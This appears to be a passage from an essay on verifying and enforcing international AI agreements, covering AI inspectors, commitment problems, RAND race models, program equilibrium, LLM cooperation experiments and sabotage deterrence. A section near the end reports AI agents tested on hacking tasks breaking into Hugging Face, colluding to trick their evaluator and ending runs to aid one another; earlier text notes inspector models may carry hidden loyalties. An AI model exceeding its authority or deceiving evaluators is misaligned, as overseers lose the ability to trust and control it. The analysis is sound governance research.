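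### AI as a neutral inspector

Unlike a human inspector, an AI inspector could forget the secrets it sees. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable AI model as a trusted third party that keeps no memory between tasks, within a system that restricts what information can go in and out. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running such models inside secure hardware, which would provide tamper-resistant evidence of what they had done.

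Ordinary software can already answer precise questions about private data, and Lawfare describes how the United States and China could use it to check each other without revealing their secrets. For example, a program can count the calculations in a training run. Such software is poorly suited to judging whether a company's code contains a new training method, and Scher would use an AI model for questions of that kind. The two governments would first agree on the model and its instructions and test it. The company would then load its code and records into a neutral data centre, where the model would read them and report only "compliant" or "possible violation". The data centre would then erase everything.

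Both sides would have to trust several things:

- **The records are complete.** An honest verdict on a selection of harmless files would be worthless, so the AI inspector depends on the hashes and sensors described earlier.
- **The model has no hidden loyalty.** Either government, or the company that trained the model, might have taught it to ignore certain violations. Hashes can show that the model in use is the one both sides approved, but they cannot show that its behaviour is safe.
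- **Nobody can fool it.** A company might write its code in a way that misleads the model.
- **The verdicts give little away.** One yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but thousands of cleverly chosen questions could reveal a design.

Two governments verifying an agreement need a single AI inspector, because separate ones would fail under either rule for finding a violation. If one accusation were enough, a rival's model could make false ones, and if both models had to agree, a country's own model could always protect it. The shared inspector could be a model that both sides have tested or one that a third party supplies, but in either case it could still have hidden loyalties.

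The secrecy that makes an AI inspector acceptable also makes its accusations hard to prove. A government accused of a violation could say the machine was wrong, and its accuser could not produce the evidence. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of letting people examine a few cases when automatic checks give an ambiguous answer. These reviewers would see some secrets, so governments would have to decide in advance who they would be and how much they could see.

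### Settling disputes about the evidence

Two great powers would probably inspect each other. In a dataset of arms control treaties reported by Uppsala University (2026), 95% of those between two parties rely on the parties' own inspectors, while 47.4% of those with more members use an international institution. Hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to organise, and a neutral body's findings are harder for the side they go against to dismiss as political. An AI agreement might therefore begin with American and Chinese inspectors and need an institution once other countries joined.

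Disagreement over the number of inspections can prevent a deal. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed only on this number when they were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963. The Soviet Union had offered two or three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. If each had a 10% chance of finding a violation, three would find it 27% of the time and seven 52% of the time. The two sides settled for a ban that left out underground tests and that each could police without entering the other's territory.

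A treaty can also give members the right to demand an inspection of a suspicious building. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows this at short notice and gives the accused no right to refuse, but no member has ever requested such an inspection. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve such searches for AI. Baker and colleagues add that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The inspectors would still only report what they found, and governments would decide how to punish a violation.

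### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot teach

Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) reviews each of the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods as a guide to checking AI. The agency inspects nuclear plants to make sure nobody diverts material to weapons. Its early system concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), although every country involved abandoned its programme or had it exposed before it had a bomb. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed how much Iraq had hidden, the agency gained wider powers to look for secret activity.

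Those discoveries came in time because building a bomb takes years, whereas a hidden training run might take a few months. Nuclear material also leaves evidence that computing does not. Inspectors can wipe a wall with a cloth and find particles of enriched uranium long after the work has stopped. They could also distinguish two Soviet missiles with identical first stages, the SS-20, which the 1987 treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it did not. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* uses this case to show how much arms control has relied on physical measurement. No comparable measurement shows what an AI model can do.

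There are fewer factories making advanced chips than mines producing uranium, and a large data centre is harder to hide than a few kilograms of plutonium. This advantage for verification may not last, because the amount of computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, which the International Atomic Energy Agency assumes is about eight kilograms, does not fall in the same way. Suppose better algorithms halved the computing needed for a dangerous AI system every year, a rate chosen only for illustration. A system that needed 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in a little over three years and 1,000 in under seven, by which time satellites could no longer detect it.

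The real rate for the most advanced systems could be quite different, and a ban on some kinds of research would slow it. Better chips would make enforcement harder by fitting the same computing power into smaller buildings. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring more companies, universities and buildings under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a method stops working its "enforcement breaking point", and they expect the search for hidden sites to reach it first. Registering chips early would help most with that search, because inspectors may one day have to find the chips sold without a record.

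## Using AI to make promises binding

Inspectors can confirm that a state is keeping an agreement today, but not that it will still do so in ten years, when it may be strong enough to break the agreement safely. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that this problem can cause war even between governments that understand each other perfectly. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. But a commitment problem can prevent a settlement when at least one side would later have a reason to break it.

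### Why a weakening state may attack

Suppose states A and B both claim an oil field worth 100 a year, and A is growing stronger. If they fight this year, each has a 50% chance of winning and keeping the whole field forever. From next year, A's chance will be 70%. A war costs each side 100, once.

Both governments value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's (a discount factor of 0.9), so an income of 100 a year forever is worth 1,000 today. War now is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = 400 to B, the same as a steady 40 a year. Next year war will be worth only 0.3 × 1,000 − 100 = 200, the same as 20 a year, so A will be able to offer B 20 a year and B will accept. The most A can give B this year is the entire 100. Peace is then worth 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 280 to B, less than the 400 from war, so B attacks.

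A would rather avoid this. It could promise B 40 a year and keep 60, worth 600 in total, compared with the 400 it expects from war. But from next year A could take 80 instead, and B would have to accept it. A binding promise of 40 a year, or slightly more to make B prefer peace, would prevent the war and leave A better off.

In this example B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects A to invade. Better knowledge of A's intentions would not help, because A is hiding nothing. Fearon applied this logic to 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing power and Russia could not credibly promise to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. He thought this made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

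In Fearon's model, whether B attacks depends largely on how fast A's power grows. In this example, B attacks only if A's chance of winning will jump from 50% to more than about 57% in a single year. If it rose to 56%, then 63%, then 70% over three years, A could keep the peace without promising anything about the future. It would give B 94 in the first year, 97 in the second and 90 in the third, then cut B's share to 20. Rapid AI progress is dangerous partly because it would leave too little time for payments like these.

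*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops it. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

A rising state can sometimes avoid the problem by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European custom of "compensation" this way. Under that custom, a power that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. If A shared enough of its AI to keep its own chance of winning below 57%, B would have no reason to attack.

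### RAND's models of the race

Whether an AI race needs binding promises depends on how countries compare the prize with the danger. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, modelled two countries that each choose either to develop AGI cautiously or to accelerate. One of them gets it first and receives *W*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *L*. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger of misuse, loss of control or conflict. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if

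(0.5 − *x*) × (*W* − *L*) > *c*

With invented values of 100 for *W*, 20 for *L* and 25% for *x*, the left-hand side is 20. The outcome then depends on whether the danger costs more or less than that:

| | Danger costs each country 10 | Danger costs each country 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for that country, 30 for the other | 50 for that country, 10 for the other |
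| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

If the danger lowers payoffs by 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even a country certain of its rival's caution would cheat, so mutual caution requires a binding promise, or inspections that would let the rival respond in time. If the danger lowers payoffs by 30, each country prefers caution as long as it expects the other to be cautious, so assurance might be enough.

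Abraham and colleagues also model countries investing over repeated rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Suppose each country sticks to one strategy and the danger lowers the payoff by 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, caution is stable only if its payoff per round before AGI arrives is at least 1.1 higher than that of accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the payoff has to be at least 10 higher. Cooperation therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. A lone accelerator would probably also do better than a cautious country before AGI arrives, and then caution would be unstable in this version however far off AGI is. Threatening to accelerate forever after a violation can still sustain caution, but only if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

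The model is more pessimistic than it needs to be because it assumes the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Under that assumption, a country gains no safety by holding back once its rival has started. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies could change if a second racer added to the danger.

Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, models competition between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, cooperation produces the most growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation could emerge once the games include the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its developers intend.

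Both RAND models assume the payoffs, so they can't show which game the two governments are actually playing. But both models suggest that a government convinced of the danger needs less binding than one that mainly sees a prize.

### Programs that can read each other

A government might be able to make a new kind of binding promise by letting an AI program act for it and showing the program to its rival. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this idea in 2004, using a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's code and then chooses the player's move. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

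In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If they choose directly, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose each player instead submits a program, which theorists call CliqueBot, that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. The two copies cooperate and earn 3 each. A player who submitted a different program would face defection and get at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

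CliqueBot is brittle, because a single extra space in the code would make it defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) describes a sturdier program, DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. An earlier mathematical result shows that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each has to prove something about the other that depends on its own decision.

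Proofs may be impossible for the AI that governments would use. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that if the other program is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible. In the alternative it studies, each program simulates the other and responds to what the simulation does. To stop them from simulating each other forever, each program sometimes skips the simulation and makes a fixed move.

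Program equilibrium leaves open who gets what, because programs can in principle support any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. In the example above, one player could always cooperate while the other defects a third of the time, so that the first averages 2 and the second about 3.7. Two governments with readable programs would still have to bargain over such terms.

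Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that know only part of what the other will do, which is closer to real life. In their simulated prisoner's dilemmas, more transparency allowed more cooperation. They count company bylaws and government constitutions as programs too. That comparison shows a weakness, because anyone can read a constitution without learning whether officials will obey it.

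### AI that follows a treaty

A less mathematical approach is to build AI systems that obey their government except when an order would break a treaty. In the oil example, A might let such a system run its armed forces and instruct it to refuse any order to push B's share below 40. This would work only if A's army could not function without the system. Otherwise, a leader who wanted to break the treaty could use human soldiers instead. The system would also need a rule for interpreting the treaty, since governments seldom admit to breaking treaties.

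In a stronger version, which Lukas Finnveden and others have discussed, rivals train one system together to carry out a compromise between their goals. The joint system could divide the oil revenue itself and prevent either side from seizing the field, instead of vetoing A's orders. Neither government would have to trust an AI that only the other had built. But engineers would need a reliable way to give the AI the agreed goals, and both governments would need to check that it had them.

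A joint system that neither government can overrule is a common authority, even if it has no officials or parliament. If one government can overrule the system, promises made through it are no more binding than that government's own. AI could make a central authority narrower and more predictable, but a system strong enough to solve the commitment problem would end anarchy in the matters it controls.

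### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents cooperate when they can bind themselves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. With no other rules, the models defected throughout. The researchers then tried four changes: repeated play with the same partner, changing partners with visible records, a mediator that could choose for the players, and contracts that moved payoffs between players.

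In the prisoner's dilemma used in the experiment, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its victim gets 0. A contract might make a lone defector pay its victim 2. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector yields 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. The cooperation that came from repeated play fell drastically when partners changed.

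Agents do less well when they have to write the terms themselves. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language models negotiated contracts in forms ranging from formal to ordinary language, and they performed poorly when the players' positions were unequal. In the commitment problem between a rising and a declining state, the positions are unequal by definition.

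Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can predict a program's behavior by reading its code. They showed the models 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with gibberish. Although this is good accuracy for reading programs, it would be poor for a treaty, because a government judging ten programs at 88% accuracy would get all of them right only 28% of the time, if the errors were independent.

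They then had agents running on a single model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Some agents tried only to maximise their score, some were also told not to deceive or exploit the other player, and some could deceive. Each pairing played ten runs of ten matches, and before each new match an agent could read its opponent's previous program.

The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the pure score-maximisers won. The agents' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and relied more on past behaviour afterwards, so reputation remained important even when agents could read each other's code.

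Another experiment imitated Hobbes's account of how people leave the state of nature. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put nine agents running on GPT-3.5 in a simulated world with little food and land, where each could farm, trade, rob or donate. A robbed agent could resist or concede. If it conceded, the robber became its permanent superior, who could take its goods but was expected to protect it from others. In one typical run, all the agents had submitted to a single ruler by day 21. Across 85 runs, robberies fell from 39% of actions before a ruler emerged to 4% afterwards, while trade rose from 13% to 23%.

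The simulation's rules produced part of this peace. An agent that had conceded could never withdraw, its own subordinates passed to the new superior automatically, and subordinates could not refuse when their superior robbed them. Robberies that met resistance were therefore almost bound to become rarer. The outcome also changed when the researchers restricted the model to its most probable answers. The agents then only robbed and resisted, which delayed a common ruler or prevented one altogether.

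All of these experiments relied on software that enforced the agents' commitments. It collected the contract payments, ran the submitted programs and made submission permanent. Governments have no equivalent, and the proposed devices are supposed to provide one. The experiments are therefore evidence that agents often cooperate once a binding device exists, but they don't show much about whether states could create one. They also give a reason to doubt that governments could solve the problem just by letting AI negotiate for them, since all six models in Tewolde and colleagues' study defected when nothing bound them.

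### Checking and replacing the agent

B has to know that the agent it examined is the one in charge. *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr 2026) describes Moltbook, an internet forum launched in January 2026 that was supposedly only for AI agents. Some of its users soon turned out to be people pretending to be agents. A government could similarly present a treaty-following agent while officers or another AI gave the real orders. Inspectors could use hashes to confirm that the approved file was running in a particular place, but they would also have to establish that it controlled the weapons and that A had no other weapons.

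The owner's ability to replace the agent is an even bigger problem. In the oil example, once A is stronger, it gains 20 a year by breaking its promise, which is worth 200 in total. The promise is binding only if A would lose more than 200 by replacing the treaty-following system with an obedient one. A might lose that much if the system ran most of its army, and removing it left A nearly defenceless for months while B could see what was happening. Alternatively, the system could require a secret key from each government before it accepted any change.

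Neither arrangement would stop A from secretly building a second army unless the system also controlled the factories and data centres needed for one. The system would then need far more power than dividing oil revenue requires. Copying A's AI to B would be simpler in some ways, since B would rely on its own strength instead of A's software.

The agents may also exceed the limits that both governments set. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI and METR that the agents worked together to trick the evaluator and that some ended their own runs to get information for others.

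These agents exceeded their authority together, although they were not enforcing a treaty and their developers were deliberately testing their ability to hack. This is a difficulty for program equilibrium, because the transparency that lets two treaty agents trust each other could also help them collude against both governments. For this reason, Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between AI agents mainly as a danger, and suggest that developers control how much agents can learn about each other.

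### The race to commit first

A device that makes promises binding can also make threats binding. Fearon observes that the declining state could avoid a preventive war if it could commit to fighting later instead of accepting worse terms. In the oil example, B might build a system that automatically starts a war in any year when B receives less than 40. From next year, A expects war to be worth 0.7 × 1,000 − 100 = 600, which equals 60 a year, so A would do just as well by keeping 60 and giving B 40. The threat would keep the peace as long as the system never misjudged what B had received.

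Both sides could do this, and the one that commits first gets the better deal. Suppose two states would normally split 100 a year equally, and war would leave each with 10. Either can install an AI that refuses anything below 80 and that nobody can change afterwards. If only one installs it, that state gets 80 and the other settles for 20. If both do, no split gives each of them 80, so they go to war.

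If *q* is the chance that the rival commits, committing is worth 80(1 − *q*) + 10*q* and waiting is worth 50(1 − *q*) + 20*q*. Committing is better whenever *q* is below 75%, so a state may do better by rushing to commit even if it thinks its rival will probably do the same. If each commits with a probability of 75%, both are indifferent between committing and waiting, and they go to war 56% of the time.

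Programs that read each other could reduce this danger if each refused to reward a demand that its rival had locked in beforehand. The refusal deters a rival only if the rival knows about it before committing, so a government that keeps its program secret until the last moment loses the benefit. Governments would be safer if they examined each other's programs and then activated them at the same time. For this to work, neither could have an irrevocable system in place before then, and each would have to check that the other did not.

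## Enforcing rules against powerful states

Rival governments may never trust an AI system to hold them to their agreements, in which case they would need someone to punish a state that broke one. Police are far stronger than a burglar, but a state that breaks an AI agreement might be one of the two strongest in the world, and might become stronger by breaking it.

### Two tests for an enforcer

An enforcer has to pass a penalty test and a time test. The penalty test requires that the chance of catching a cheat, multiplied by what the cheat then loses, exceed the gain from cheating. At a 90% chance of detection, the loss must be more than about 1.1 times the gain (1 ÷ 0.9), so the enforcer must undo the gain and take slightly more. At 30%, the loss must be more than about 3.3 times the gain, so the enforcer must undo the gain and impose a further penalty of more than twice the gain.

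To pass the time test, the enforcer must detect the violation, choose a response and carry it out within the breakout time, because nobody can punish a state that has already gained a decisive advantage.

Penalties are less likely to deter powerful states, because other countries can do them only limited harm. If the worst harm other countries could do to a nuclear power were 1.5 times its gain from cheating, they would have to catch it at least 67% of the time to deter it. If cheating could win it control of the world, there might be no penalty large enough.

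### A secret AI project

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines both tests in one model. Two countries agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. The follower, which is six months behind, then considers restarting in secret. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to it and a successful breakout 3.2. If the leader finds out in time, it resumes development, and the follower ends up in a race worth 1.0. Undetected cheating therefore gains the follower 0.7, and discovery lowers its payoff by 2.2, so a 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter it.

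This penalty needs no army or court. It is also believable, because the leader would rather race (worth 1.0) than go on waiting while its rival advances (0.6). But if the chance of discovery is 32%, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Gan also assumes that each country would spend no more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's numbers, even if each spent that much, a breakout at the start of the pause would have a 51% chance of success.

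The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to stop a secret project before the follower catches up. At first the follower would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, because it advances partly by copying, which slows down as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips, and in the model their computing power doubles every six months. The follower would therefore need only 8.6 months after a year of the pause, and 5.7 after two years. If the leader takes five months to find a secret project, one to choose a response and two to carry it out, its total of eight months is fast enough during the first year but too slow well before the end of the second.

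Gan finds that the agreement can hold for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, proposes a five-year pause by the United States and China in its Plan A. Gan's payoffs are illustrative, and the model treats the leader as beaten once the follower overtakes it. But with the same numbers, a leader that restarted on schedule after three years would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to attack.

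The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of winning under Plan A and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A reader objected that China might sign and cheat just to slow the United States down. The objection has some force, because a cheating state's gain in the penalty test includes any benefit from its rival's restraint, even if its own project fails.

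Under the ban on superintelligence drafted by Scher and colleagues, a country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's council called for an inspection, the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. These steps could take about a week, but every council member would have to approve the inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory.

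Governments could also make the time test easier to meet by lengthening breakout time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries gave up their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against recommending this because they think inspectors can track the chips, and they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

### The Security Council's record

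The UN Security Council has twice authorised a major war against an invader. North Korea attacked the South on 25 June 1950, and within two days the Council had called on members to help repel the attack. The Soviet Union could have vetoed this, but it was boycotting the Council because the defeated Nationalists still held China's seat. The Council asked the United States to command the combined force, and fifteen other countries sent combat troops. The Soviet delegate returned in August and blocked further Council action.

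Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The Council demanded its withdrawal the same day, imposed trade sanctions four days later, and in November authorised force if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. Bombing began two days after that deadline, five and a half months after the invasion. This was soon enough because holding Kuwait did not make Iraq stronger than its opponents. In Gan's model, the whole breakout after a two-year pause would take 5.7 months, and the enforcer would first have to find the project, whereas Iraq's invasion was obvious from the start.

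Neither invader had nuclear weapons or a veto, and the Council has never authorised force against a permanent member.

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors supervised the destruction of large stocks of Iraqi chemical weapons, although Iraq repeatedly obstructed them. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days to punish it. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and none returned for nearly four years. When the United States and its allies invaded in 2003, they said Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but they found no stockpiles. Punishing a country can thus deprive the enforcer of the information it needs to pass the penalty test next time.

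North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and tested its first bomb 45 months later. Other countries knew about the program and had time to act, but they could not find a penalty both large enough and tolerable for themselves. A war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery, and China feared a collapse on its border. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, but North Korea had carried out five more tests by the end of 2017. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions, which shows that a permanent member can use its veto to protect its friends as well as itself.

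### National armies, a world army and chip controls

Wendt thought national armies could enforce a world state's decisions under contract, much as they did for the UN Security Council in Korea and Kuwait. That works against a weak violator. But if enforcers need twice the violator's strength, the other countries together have enough only when the violator has less than a third of the world's military strength. If countries with only half of the remaining strength take part, the limit falls to a fifth. The United States accounted for about 37% of world military spending in 2024. Nuclear weapons would deter an attack on a great power even if the coalition were much larger.

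A standing world force would not have to wait for volunteers, but it would have to be stronger than any single country. In September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on principles for complete disarmament, including a UN peace force. They disagreed on whether inspectors could check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed, and the plan was never carried out.

Governments could instead stop selling AI chips to a violator. This hurts a country that needs to buy more, but it does nothing about the chips the country already has. If everyone else doubles their computing power every six months, a violator that gets no new chips takes six months to lose half its computing power relative to theirs, by which time a four-month breakout would be over. Smuggling weakens the penalty further. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*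 (2025) judged that large volumes of AI chips were probably reaching China illegally.

Off-switches would be much faster. Scher and colleagues mention that American and Chinese officials could install them in each other's large chip clusters, or require chips to have licences that several countries must keep renewing. They left both ideas out of their draft to keep its deterrence measures to a minimum. An off-switch could punish a nuclear power without an invasion, and a body that controlled all of them would be a common authority over computing. But it would have no control over hidden chips, and a government might fear that its rival would use the switches in an unrelated dispute.

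Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies. It would require military AI to be recognisably different from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, but would not limit AI itself. Companies would join because governments might pay more for approved systems and shut others out of valuable markets. Exclusion seriously hurts a company, but it would probably matter much less to a great power with its own AI industry.

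All these methods work only if governments are willing to use them. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's inspectors could tell a government that its rival had cheated, but could not give it the means to respond or a reason to stay in the agreement as the balance of power changed.

### Threats of sabotage

Rivals could also enforce limits on each other without an agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They argued that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It would threaten to sabotage the project, perhaps first by secretly corrupting a training run, then by open cyberattack, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. They called the result "mutual assured AI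 malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they recommended that governments say in advance what would trigger each step, and build data centres far from cities.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes this as a possible default that would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to damage it. It cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber operations against the programmes of Iran and North Korea. None of the three targeted countries could have retaliated with nuclear weapons when its programme began, and North Korea built the bomb anyway. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors within weeks.

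The hardest part of enforcement may be seeing what rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals cannot reliably observe the milestones that are supposed to trigger sabotage. Suppose, for illustration, that a real breakout begins in 2% of years, and that intelligence agencies notice 90% of breakouts but also raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Then only 27% of alarms would be real, and a government that attacked at every alarm would usually hit an innocent project. Waiting for a second, independent and equally reliable sign would raise the chance that the breakout is real to 87%, but it would also delay the response.

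In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists three ways for a country to avert attacks on its AI project. It can harden or hide the project, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals, for example by sharing technology. Hiding the project would make false alarms more likely. It is hard to threaten retaliation for a covert attack, because the victim may not know who was responsible, or whether sabotage or an ordinary fault made a training run fail.

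*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence by sabotage could lead to war. If AI projects became too secure for covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn these threats into stable deterrence. They may be right that countries would make such threats, but that makes the measures more important, not more likely to work. Even stable deterrence would leave international anarchy in place, because each country would still decide for itself when to attack.

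| Enforcer | Penalty for a great power | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National armies under a common mandate | War, if anyone dares | Months | Members may not join in |
| Standing world force | War, unless great powers disarm first | Possibly weeks | Has to be stronger than any country |
| Ban on chip sales | Slower growth in computing power | Months to years | Smuggling and existing chips |
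| Off-switches | Loss of declared data centres | Hours | Hidden chips, and use in other disputes |
| Resuming the race | Loss of the agreement's benefits | Immediate | Brings back the original danger |
| Sabotage by a rival | Delay or loss of the project | Days to months | False alarms and escalation |

### Do people choose to live under sanctions?

Laboratory experiments suggest that people come to prefer groups that punish cheats, even if they dislike the idea at first. In 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let participants move between two groups in which everyone could contribute to a common pot. Members of one group could also reward those who contributed and punish those who did not. Participants initially avoided that group, but eventually the whole population moved there and cooperated strongly. Seven European laboratories later repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants.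 Five reproduced the original results, and the other two found a weaker effect that still favoured the group with sanctions.

In games like this, punishing a cheat takes few tokens. Suppose 12 people each have 20 tokens, and the experimenter multiplies whatever they put in the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. Each token in the pot returns only 0.13 to the person who contributed it, so someone who contributes nothing ends up about 17 tokens better off than if they had contributed all 20. If each token spent on punishment takes three away from the cheat, the other eleven can cancel that gain by spending six between them. Everyone sees who contributed, so cheats are always detected.

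Great powers can rarely punish each other with so little harm to themselves. Trade sanctions against a large economy may cost the countries that impose them about as much as they cost the target, and a country with nuclear weapons can hit back. Participants who stayed in the group without sanctions were also worse off, so they had a reason to leave, but a great power might do very well outside an agreement that restrains everyone else.

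*Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* (2018) points out that punishment by peers often wastes a lot of resources. In its experiments, people punished much less when they could both move between groups and agree on what counted as proper behaviour. Members of an AI treaty could similarly agree in advance which training runs are forbidden and what follows a violation, so that they would have less to argue about in a crisis.

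### Who restrains the enforcer

An enforcer strong enough to punish a great power could abuse that strength even if no dictator captured it. In Korea the UN force drove the invaders back and then advanced far into the North, which brought China into the war. The 1990 resolution on Kuwait authorised "all necessary means" and had no end date, and the United States and Britain cited it in 2003 to justify invading Iraq. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO kept bombing until rebels overthrew the government. Russia and China, which had abstained, later vetoed resolutions on Syria, and Russia cited Libya as a reason.

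If a Security Council mandate to use force has no end date, a permanent member that is enforcing it can veto any attempt to end it. An end date would be safer because other permanent members could stop the operation by refusing to renew the mandate. However, they could also stop it too early, and a violator might simply wait for the mandate to expire.

The draft by Scher and colleagues permits attacks on forbidden projects only as a last resort and in proportion to the danger. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not annex territory or change the target state's government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review each attack afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, a council member that attacked the wrong site could block any finding against itself.

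Automated weapons would help an enforcer with both tests. Governments would risk fewer of their own soldiers, so their threats would be easier to believe, and machines could act within minutes of an order. But a violator could use automated weapons too, and would have more reason to strike first if it expected a very fast attack. An enforcer that acted automatically on the first alarm would also repeat the mistake in the earlier example, attacking innocent projects almost three times out of four. It could instead switch off a suspect data centre for a few days at the first alarm, and use force only after a second, independent sign. If the first alarm was false, the owner would lose only some computing time.

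## Choosing how much authority to centralise

An enforcer might abuse its power, so governments have good reason to give a common authority no more than a rule requires. They can do this because many arrangements lie between anarchy and world government.

### Order in exchange for compliance

*Regional hierarchy* (Lake 2009) describes authority between states as a bargain. A dominant state provides order by protecting a weaker state from attack, keeping its property safe and making other countries' promises to it more reliable. In return, the weaker state accepts the dominant state's right to give it certain commands. No law creates this right, and the weaker state will stop recognising it if the dominant state stops providing order.

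Lake treats hierarchy as a matter of degree, which depends on how many of a state's actions another state can rightfully command. Suppose country B accepts that country A may forbid it to ally with A's rivals, but doesn't accept that A may order it to join a war. A has some authority over B, and would have more if B also accepted a duty to send troops. An empire that decides nearly everything for its subjects is at the far end of this scale, and protectorates and spheres of influence are between that and no authority at all.

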